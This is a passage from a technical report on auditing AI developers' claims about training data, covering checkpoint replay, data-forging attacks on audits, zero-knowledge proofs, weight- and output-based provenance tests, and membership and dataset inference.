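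In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore address a harder problem, which they call proof of training data. The developer must convince the auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights, and must not be able to pass off a different dataset using any feasible amount of computing. An auditor could check the claim by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead combine three checks that require less computing.

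### Replaying part of the run

The auditor picks two neighboring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the data that the transcript lists for that stretch, and compares the outcome with the later one. If the transcript gives the checkpoints Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and the replay ends at Ŵᵢ, then:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ )

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the distance between the replay's final weights and the recorded checkpoint by the average distance that the weights moved. If the weights moved 10 units and the replay ended 0.1 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 0.01. The auditor accepts the stretch if the error is below a tolerance, ε, chosen so that honestly reported stretches nearly always pass.

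Even an honest replay can miss, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does so again, and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny, but training feeds each result into the next step. (The same rounding troubles anyone who tries to repeat a model's test answers.)

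Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues stress in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that results can still differ between machines. A different type of GPU may add numbers in a different order, or round once where the original rounded twice. Software can force different types of GPU to calculate in exactly the same way, but this slows training.

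### Memorized text and a fixed order

Replay costs too much to use on every stretch, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs no training. They found that a language model briefly predicts the text it has just trained on better than other text. They measure this with the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text well. For a text d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

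Held-out texts are similar texts that the developer kept out of training. M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then slowly fades. The data declared for each stretch of training should therefore have its highest average M at the checkpoint that ends the stretch. This peak is missing if the developer made up that checkpoint instead of training the model to produce it.

A variation estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor measures the jump in M for a sample of texts, and marks the level that the lowest 10 percent of held-out texts fall below. Texts that the model really trained on seldom fall that low. The auditor then computes:

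λ = share of declared texts below the mark ÷ share of held-out texts below the mark

If 4 percent of the declared texts fall below the mark, λ is 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.4, so the developer skipped at most about 40 percent of them, and possibly none. A high λ is a reason to replay the stretch.

A developer could still try to build a false history that replays correctly, for instance by claiming that training began from weights that were already nearly finished. Choi and colleagues prevent this by taking the choice of starting point and data order away from the developer. Both have to come from a seed, which the developer computes from the dataset:

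s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a number the developer picks to run more than one experiment on the same data. A public random-number generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of one document changes the seed and the whole order, so if a developer swapped a document after training, the new order would not fit its checkpoints. The auditor can recompute the seed from the documents' hashes alone. The last documents in the order are the held-out texts, so the developer cannot handpick them.

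### The 2023 experiments

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. The memorization peak appeared in both families. It was clearer in larger models but weakened toward the end of training. They estimate that testing 1 percent of the texts in every stretch and checking the seed would take 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training, not counting replays.

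They then made false transcripts of several kinds:

| False transcript | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | Weights jump at the join, and memory of earlier data stops there |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memorization peak |
| Declared data that the model never saw | A high λ, which a replay can confirm |
| Undeclared data added to one stretch | Weights move unusually far, and the replay does not match |

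Memorization tests do not help find undeclared data, because the auditor does not have the texts to test. In the experiments, the researchers added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to one stretch of training, and replay exposed both additions. But an auditor replays only a few stretches, and a modest addition to a few others may not change the weights enough to be noticed. Liu and Sharma (2026) repeated the memorization test in *Training Witnesses* and confirmed that it could not reliably detect added data.

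Choi and colleagues warned that their method could not yet find copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers), since both may involve very little data. The method can also miss small direct edits to the weights. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts, because the developer cannot hash that data before it exists.

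### How hard a transcript is to forge

Any tolerance for rounding errors gives a developer some room to lie about its training data. Suppose a batch, the group of texts that a model learns from in one step, contains a page from a pirated book. The developer might declare a batch without the page and blame the small mismatch on rounding. Researchers call this data forging. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance above zero, forging is possible in theory if the batches are large enough.

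Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested published data forging methods on four small networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. They first replayed each training run ten times to measure how much honest replays differ. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the largest difference was about 10⁻⁶. When they used the forging methods to replace a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the honest difference, so any auditor who had measured the honest difference would notice the forgery.

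The margin was much smaller in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that developers often use for large models. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was still about 100 times too large. But when the forger replaced one text in a batch of 100, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than the rounding error in honest training. The forgeries also worked at some points in training and failed badly at others. This protects an auditor when the same text comes up many times in training, because the forger has to succeed every time. A large language model may see each document only once, as in the run by Donaghy and colleagues, so this protection may be weak where auditors most need it.

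Setting the tolerance is also difficult. For one network, replays on the same type of GPU differed by about 10⁻⁸, while replays on another type differed by 10⁻⁷, or by 10⁻⁶ in deterministic mode. An auditor who set the tolerance from their own machine would reject an honest developer that had trained on the other type. Baluta and colleagues argue for no tolerance, since the same seeds, software and hardware should give exactly the same result. Suliman and colleagues reply that the original hardware is often unavailable. Several systems from 2026 try to make exact replay practical.

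### Commit, seal, challenge and replay

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, deal with a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a language model. The company might skip steps to save money, change the agreed settings, or invent records. It uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The audit has four stages:

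1. Commit. Before training, both sides fix the base model, the settings and the dataset. During training, the company makes a salted hash of the record of each step, which covers the batch, the loss, the size of the weight change and the state of the training software. It saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
2. Seal. When training ends, the company sends the auditor the final hash of the whole chain of records. It can no longer change a record without detection.
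3. Challenge. Only now does a random draw decide which steps the auditor will check. The full design takes the random number from a public source, though the prototype generated it locally.
4. Replay. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step, and compares the results with the records. They have to match bit for bit.

The company has to seal its records before it knows which steps the auditor will pick, so its best hope is that the draw misses the bad ones. With N steps, k bad ones and s checks, the chance of picking at least one bad step is:

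P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 200 steps, 5 bad ones and 10 checks, this works out as:

1 − (190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.228

An auditor who checks ten of 200 training steps at random has a 22.8 percent chance of picking at least one of five bad steps. The chance falls to 5 percent if only one step is bad and rises to 40.9 percent if ten are. To have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of five bad steps, the auditor would need to check 74 steps. These figures count only the chosen steps, but replaying training from a checkpoint also tests the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. With a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks would cover at least one of five bad steps 55 percent of the time.

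Xia and colleagues tried to do better by checking suspicious training steps first. Their software ranks the steps by how unusual the reported loss and weight change are, assigns about four-fifths of the checks to the top 15 percent, and spreads the rest over the remaining steps. It uses the reported figures only to help choose which steps to check, and whether a step passes depends on the replay.

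They measured the effect on a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, aiming for a 90 percent chance of picking a bad step:

| Misconduct | Checks at random | Checks using the ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% shorter |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% shorter |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% longer |

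The learning rate controls how far the weights move in each step, so raising it has a visible effect. The skipped updates did not stand out, and the auditor wasted checks on legitimate steps at the top of the ranking. Xia and colleagues also chose the number of checks knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not know. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect is probably safer choosing steps at random.

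In a trial on a model with 7 billion parameters, researchers planted a false loss, a false weight change and a skipped update in a 100-step training run. An audit of ten randomly chosen steps accepted the first seven and stopped after rejecting the eighth, where the reported weight change was zero but replaying the step gave 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. It never reached the skipped update, but a separate check of that step detected it.

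When the hardware and software matched, the researchers used exact replay to reproduce all 2,100 steps they tried, bit for bit, across three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But running in deterministic mode and keeping the records slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, with the largest slowdown for long texts. A passed audit shows only that the checked steps agree with the records, so the developer could still have been dishonest about the rest of the run, or the agreed data could be harmful.

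### What a sample of the run can miss

Replay takes a lot of compute, so an auditor might prefer to judge a run from its statistics alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in SciCheck, their system for scientific training runs, on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The auditor trains a reference model and looks for suspicious differences between its statistics and those of the submitted run. This exposed some kinds of tampering. But the researchers also fabricated runs by stopping the training early and filling in the rest with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the best detector rated the fabricated one as more suspicious only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

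Replaying random segments exposed the fabricated runs, and the chance of catching one follows the same rule as sampling the blocks of a stored file. If 10 percent of a run is fake, the auditor needs to replay 29 segments for a 95 percent chance of catching it, since the chance of missing every fake segment is 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, largely because the reference run is a full-length training run. The replays took under 1.5 seconds per submission and accounted for most of the accuracy, so an auditor who can replay segments gains little from the statistics.

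Nguyen and colleagues also point out that, under their protocol, a developer could commit honest segments from one run and submit a model from another. To prevent this, the auditor has to check that each segment begins with the final weights of the previous one and that the last segment ends with the submitted model, which only requires comparing hashes.

During training, Liu and Sharma's software records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, and immediately repeats about 1 percent of the updates. If a developer tampers with 100 updates, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 300, it is 95 percent. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19 percent longer. The software produces a certificate that an auditor can check on one ordinary processor core. The auditor can also use it to check whether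 a given text, such as the questions of a test, was in the training data.

This shifts most of the work to the developer, but it also puts the checking program on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make tampering difficult, and assume that the developer can't copy the program's behavior or change the program without being detected. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, but a company facing a large lawsuit would have far more reason to break this protection.

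The largest language-model training run that outsiders can replay exactly is Gensyn's OPEN-1B. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about a month. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Their software fixes the order of the data, the order of every sum and the way each number is rounded, so an ordinary computer, even one without a GPU, gets exactly the same result as the original 48 GPUs. To replay a step, the computer does the work of each GPU in turn and adds up the results in the same order.

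This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software. In tests by Donaghy and colleagues, a machine with eight GPUs replayed 40,000 tokens a second. At that speed, replaying the whole training run would take 116 days, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Until somebody has replayed a step, its published hash is only an unverified claim by the developer. Replay relies on Gensyn's proprietary software library, which an auditor would also have to examine.

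The run shows how much depends on the size of the lie. Its steps form about 810 stretches between saved checkpoints, and one eight-GPU machine could replay a stretch in about three hours. If Gensyn had secretly scattered 10,000 extra books through the data, each stretch would contain about 12 of them, and a single exact replay would almost certainly find the mismatch. One extra book would usually affect only one stretch. An auditor who spent four days replaying 29 stretches would have this chance of finding it:

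29 ÷ 810 ≈ 3.6 percent

An auditor can exactly replay a handful of stretches of the training run to test a developer's claim that it kept an entire pirate library out of training. Confirming that the developer never used one particular novel requires replaying every stretch. Even then, the result covers only the declared run, and the developer may have trained other models it never mentioned.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

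A developer has to open its files to an auditor who replays the training. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that, because it shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In principle, a developer could commit to a dataset and prove that the declared training on it produced the model, without showing the auditor the dataset or the model.

Proving so many calculations is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about ten days.

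Liang and colleagues' own system is faster because it proves much less. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses some texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves what score the model gets on those texts. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, making the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it takes less than half a second. At 13 billion parameters, making the proof takes 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues obtained these times by measuring the main types of calculation separately and adding them up. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers.

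zkLLMPoT is useful when a developer has to show that a particular model reaches a promised score but wants to keep the model's weights secret. Despite its name, it does not prove anything about how the developer trained the model or on what data, so a developer that had trained on pirated books could still produce a valid proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June 2026, want to prove the training itself, but only for random samples of it. During training, the GPUs would hash several intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices belonging to the auditor would hash the traffic between machines, so that the developer could not invent a computation that never took place. Later the auditor would name a step and some random entries in its results. The developer would run that step again and prove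 that the entries follow from the data, weights and model design it had committed to. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, a check of 4,605 random ones would miss this with a probability of:

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

They describe three kinds of proof. The first covers the first step of training and ties the committed files to a real computation. The second covers later steps that the auditor picks. The third keeps a running total, for example of computing power used, and shows that it has stayed under a limit declared in advance.

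| System | Model size | What it proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | One full training step | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | A score on chosen text | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A score on chosen text | 131 seconds |
| Proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion | Sampled parts of pretraining | Estimated 2–10% added to training cost |

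Baker and colleagues had estimated that proving a training run would take roughly 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself, so 2 to 10 percent would be an enormous improvement. But nobody has built the system. Its designers list thirteen unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. They think the riskiest part is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change. Earlier systems have done this only after converting the model's numbers into a simpler format, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. Proving only a sample of training steps also has the same weakness as replaying only a sample, because the auditor may never pick the step that used a single undeclared book.

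### The distance to a frontier run

Experiments with exact replay are still far smaller than the training of a leading model. The ReplayAudit runs lasted a few hundred steps and changed only the small set of added weights. OPEN-1B was a full pretraining run, but Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, OPEN-1B took:

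6 × 1.61 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹

Meta's run was therefore about 10,000 times larger.

No company is likely to accept a fivefold slowdown on a run that costs $100 million. Deterministic mode on a single type of hardware slows training much less. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, well below the 13 to 50 percent that Xia and colleagues measured. The slowdown depends heavily on the length of the texts and the software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also warn that there is no efficient deterministic method yet for some ways of splitting a very large model among GPUs.

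To replay training in deterministic mode, the auditor needs the same chips and software as the developer. If a $100 million run has a hundred evenly spaced checkpoints, replaying the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints costs about $1 million. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could replay that stretch and save more checkpoints along the way. The auditor would then pick one of the shorter stretches and ask the developer to do the same for it, repeating this until a stretch was small enough for the auditor to check independently.

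These methods are also less suited to the way leading models are now trained. Many models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, and go through long reinforcement learning after pretraining. The zero-knowledge proposal does not yet cover either. An auditor could still use replay to check the updates made during reinforcement learning if the developer had saved every text the model generated and every score it received. But there is no dataset to hash in advance, so the seed cannot fix the order of the data, and the auditor has less protection against a training history that the developer made up afterwards.

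Even where replay is technically possible, the developer may refuse because sharing a full transcript would reveal its training data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Random challenges expose only a few batches, but each one also reveals a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. This was not a problem for OPEN-1B because Gensyn wanted to publish everything.

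Choi and colleagues suggest giving the auditor only hashes of the files and sending the files themselves to an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. For a leading model, those computers would have to match the original hardware, and often only the developer or its cloud company would have enough suitable chips. The auditor would then depend on their machines, much as the news publishers depended on machines they didn't own when they searched OpenAI's training data.

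## What weights and outputs reveal when records are missing

An auditor cannot replay training if the developer has lost the transcript or refuses to share it, but can still test the model. Its weights may show that it descends from another model, and this evidence is often overwhelming. Its outputs may show that the developer trained it on certain texts, though the evidence about any single text is usually weak.

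### Comparing the weights of two models

Developers often build a new model from an existing one by fine-tuning it, removing parts of it or merging it with others. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for whether two models started from separate random weights.

The method relies on a symmetry. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own weights, and reordering the units together with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, and the usual training methods treat every position alike, so every order of the finished units is equally likely.

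Suppose models A and B are unrelated. A should then resemble B no more closely than a shuffled copy of A does. The auditor makes 99 shuffled copies and measures how closely each one resembles B. If the original A is the closest of the 100, the p-value (the chance of a result this strong from unrelated models) is:

1 ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.01

Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves the units in place, so unit 5 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 5 of its parent.

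A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar one in B, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. Five units have 120 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance 0.8 percent of the time. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 11,008 units of this kind in each of its 32 layers. Statisticians know how much a random shuffle tends to correlate with the original order, so the auditor can calculate a p-value for each layer and combine them.

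The p-value is valid whatever data the developers used. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models on the same data from different random starting weights. The p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, as expected for unrelated models. They then compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models built like Llama 2 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values too small for ordinary software to represent. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

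### What survives later changes

Heavy fine-tuning did not hide a model's origin. Llemma, one of the 21 models, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

The first test fails if a model has been pruned, meaning shrunk by removing units or layers, because the two models no longer have the same shape. It also fails if the units have been reordered. The second test handles both cases. It uses two sets of weights in each layer whose units must stay in the same order for the model to work. For each set, it matches the units of one model to those of the other, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Zhu and colleagues used this test to work out which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. They could also still identify a model after replacing any one of its 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained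 one. They have no proof that the test's results are exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs of models the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be.

Saving a model in a new file format changes its hash but not its weights, so the tests still work. Lowering its precision changes the weights slightly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that one older method of comparing weights stayed reliable on most models after this change, but was unstable on OLMo 2 7B. *SELF* (2025) recognized fine-tuned and pruned relatives of Llama 2 7B, including some fine-tuned models that older methods missed. It also linked a merged model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to the models it was made from.

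Many of these newer methods give a similarity score instead of a p-value, so their error rates have to come from trials. *modelDNA* (2026) reports perfect separation and no false positives on artificial models made for testing, but describes such tests as "a floor, not a claim". Its benchmark of real models has 15 suspects and 107 difficult comparisons between unrelated models. Even a perfect score on those 107 would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8 percent:

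1 − 0.05^(1/107) ≈ 0.028

A positive result from Zhu and colleagues' test does not show whether one model descends from the other or both were fine-tuned from the same ancestor. The test also treats two models as independent if one was trained from scratch on the other's answers, a process called distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also counts distilled models as unrelated, because they inherit no weights. A negative result therefore does not show that a developer made no use of a competitor's model.

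### Tracing descent from outputs

Sometimes the auditor can only query a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether that model derives from a suspected parent, using the order of the parent's training data. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and their fine-tuned descendants keep this pattern. The auditor takes a random sample of the parent's training texts, measures how well the suspect model predicts each one, and correlates the results with the texts' order in the parent's training. If the parent's developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model could show a correlation only by chance, so the test gives an exact p-value.

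The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them convincing. With a correlation of 0.01 and a million texts:

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard errors, or p ≈ 10⁻²³

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In three of the exceptions, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The test also works on a service that returns text without probabilities, but it takes more effort.

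It also exposed an error in the records of a widely used research model. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the model's outputs matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). An auditor could catch a developer's false statement about training data in the same way.

The test requires the order of the parent model's training data, which few companies publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The evidence is less reliable when the auditor has only text generated by the suspect model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this case with 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B, comparing the model with two others trained on the same final data in a different order. The median p-value was 0.0014, but the p-value was 0.06 or higher in a quarter of trials.

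Auditors who don't have the training order can compare how models answer the same prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned 163 models to the right family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. *TokenPrint* (2026) looked for the parents of five models that DeepSeek made by training existing models on answers from its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the true parent ranked first for only one of the five models, but in the top two for all five.

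These methods can suggest which models to examine, but they are poor evidence of copying. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its descendant. *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) states that "Similarity is not provenance" and lists distinguishing fine-tuning from distillation as an open problem.

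### Testing for a single text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. The simplest version treats a low loss on the text as a sign of training, but a model also predicts a cliché well without having trained on it. Better tests subtract the loss of a reference model, which is a similar model trained without the text. The memorization test on a declared transcript could compare checkpoints from before and after training on a text, but when records are missing, the auditor may have only the finished model.

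Many early studies that reported success with these tests used old web pages as members (texts in the training data) and pages written after training as non-members, so a test could succeed by recognizing newer topics. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that without this difference in dates, the tests barely beat guessing on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts a model had already trained on with texts from the same dataset that it had not yet reached in training. No test did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

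Researchers often summarize such tests by the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well a strong test could do. The test checks whether the suspect model more closely resembles reference models trained with a given text or those trained without it. With 128 reference models and ordinary training, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion.

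Even the highest scores were unreliable. For a model with 140 million parameters, 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were not in the training data. Half the texts in the pool were.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the most realistic measurement of how well tests can detect whether a document was in the training data, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, replacing some documents with new ones. The new documents came from 7,814 pairs matched for similar length, source and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair was included. The published model, trained on the same sequence without the new documents, served as a nearly perfect reference. For documents included once, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members (documents not in the training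 data), the main test found only 3.8 percent of members.

### How much a positive result should count

To tell a judge how strongly to believe that a flagged text was in the training data, an auditor needs the test's false-positive and false-negative rates and a prior, the probability before the test that the text was included. An AUC alone does not provide these. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should report how many members of the training set a test finds at a very low false-positive rate, because average accuracy does not show whether the test can confidently identify anyone's data.

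Suppose a test flags 20 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members, and other evidence gives a 10 percent chance that a disputed article was in the training data. A flag multiplies the odds by 20:

prior odds = 10 : 90 = 1 : 9  
new odds = 20 × (1 : 9) = 20 : 9  
new probability = 20 ÷ 29 ≈ 69%

If the test does not flag the article, the probability falls only from 10 to about 8 percent, because the test misses most members.

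The results of Banaei and colleagues give a range of values for the same calculation. All the tests below wrongly flag 1 percent of non-members:

| Test | Members flagged | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best result without a reference model | 1.6% | 15% |
| Near-perfect reference, one threshold for all documents | 3.8% | 30% |
| Same, adjusted for how noisy each document's score is | 8.8% | 49% |
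| Same, with a separate threshold for each type of document | 31.4% | 78% |
| Near-perfect reference, papers included eight times | 79% | 90% |

The last figure is imprecise because it rests on only about 100 pairs. How often a flag is correct also depends heavily on the share of candidates that are members. If that share is only 0.2 percent, more than 99 of every 100 documents the 3.8 percent test flags are not members.

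### The dispute over false positives

All these calculations assume the auditor knows the false-positive rate. In the example above, if the test really flags 5 percent of non-members, the article's probability rises to only 31 percent instead of 69. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. To measure it directly, someone would have to train the same model many times without the disputed text and count how often the test still flags it. Outsiders don't know the full dataset or the training method, and could not afford the training runs.

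Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts, but Zhang and colleagues reject the usual substitutes. Articles published after training differ from the training texts in subject and style. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have collected a newspaper's articles a year earlier, so the ones from just before the cutoff may never have been in the training data.

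An author's unpublished drafts are an unreliable comparison, even though the developer could not have trained on them. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the developer may have trained on their writing instead of the text itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and that the rejected draft was about Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter so often.

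Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Training a model on scientific papers also made it better at predicting similar papers that they had left out of the training data. This shift was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from including a paper once. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already imagined a court case in which an auditor accuses a company of using sensitive data, and the company responds by showing that the test also flags similar records the company never used.

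The objection applies most strongly to outsiders. An auditor with enough access could ask the developer to repeat a late stage of training without the disputed documents, much as Banaei and colleagues did. Even when their reference run used the data in a different order, their method kept 92 percent of the advantage over guessing that it had with a near-perfect reference. But this requires the developer to have kept the earlier checkpoint and the rest of the data, and those records are often missing.

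### Testing a whole dataset

Weak signals from many texts can add up. Dataset inference compares a suspect collection with similar texts that were definitely not in training, and tests whether the model predicts the suspect collection better on average. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average advantage of an included document was 0.71 times the spread of the differences between pairs. To detect it 80 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-positive rate, an auditor needs:

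(1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.71² ≈ 12.3, so 13 pairs

By the same formula, a false-positive rate of one in a million would require just over 60 pairs. These figures assume a near-perfect reference. The 5 percent test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the public checkpoint from before the final stage of training.

The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison set. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. Dataset inference was correct in 28 of 32 cases when the comparison texts came from a random split of the same source, and it never wrongly indicated that a model had been trained on the texts being tested. It did worse on OLMo 2, where the comparison texts were each benchmark's official test questions. There it wrongly indicated training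 on two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, at all three model sizes, possibly because their training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

Errors remain even with a well-matched comparison set. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only a model's answers. In one trial with matched data, it wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models that had not been trained on the dataset, and in another it flagged 3 of 20. A court would probably want a much lower false positive rate.

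*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) creates an artificial comparison set. Some documents contain random identifiers, and an auditor can generate new ones of the same type that nobody has published. The researchers made 127 for each real identifier. If the model has never trained on the real identifier, that identifier should rank first among the 128 only about 0.8 percent of the time. This method can work for data published years ago, but only if the data contains such identifiers.

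### Planted strings and verbatim copies

Publishers can prepare for a future dispute by planting random strings in their texts. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to each article. After the developer has trained its model, the auditor checks how well the model predicts the real number compared with the alternatives. If N numbers were possible and the real one is among the k that the model predicts best, then:

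false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

If there are a billion possible numbers, counting a rank in the top 1,000 as a match gives a false positive rate of at most one in a million. The publisher must choose the number at random before publication, and the number must not influence anything else in the training data. The publisher also needs a trustworthy record of the choice, such as a timestamped commitment. A negative result means little, because ordinary data cleaning may have removed the string.

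A watermark spreads the signal through the text itself, as *LexiMark* (2025) does by replacing selected words with synonyms. On a model with 7 billion parameters, six marked records and six comparison records were enough to get an average p-value below 0.05. But the researchers had fine-tuned the model on those records, which probably leaves a stronger trace than one appearance in pretraining.

The third remedy is to get the model to reproduce the text. If a short prompt leads a model to continue a news article word for word for several sentences, the match is unlikely to be chance, because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. The passage should be long and distinctive, and must not appear in the prompt, so ChatGPT reproducing an article it has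 just looked up is poor evidence that the article was in its training data.

If a model reproduces a text verbatim, that does not show where the developer got it, because other websites may have quoted it. Models never reproduce most of their training text verbatim. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training texts among their 1,000 highest-scoring texts, and estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts.

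### Using the tests to check an inventory

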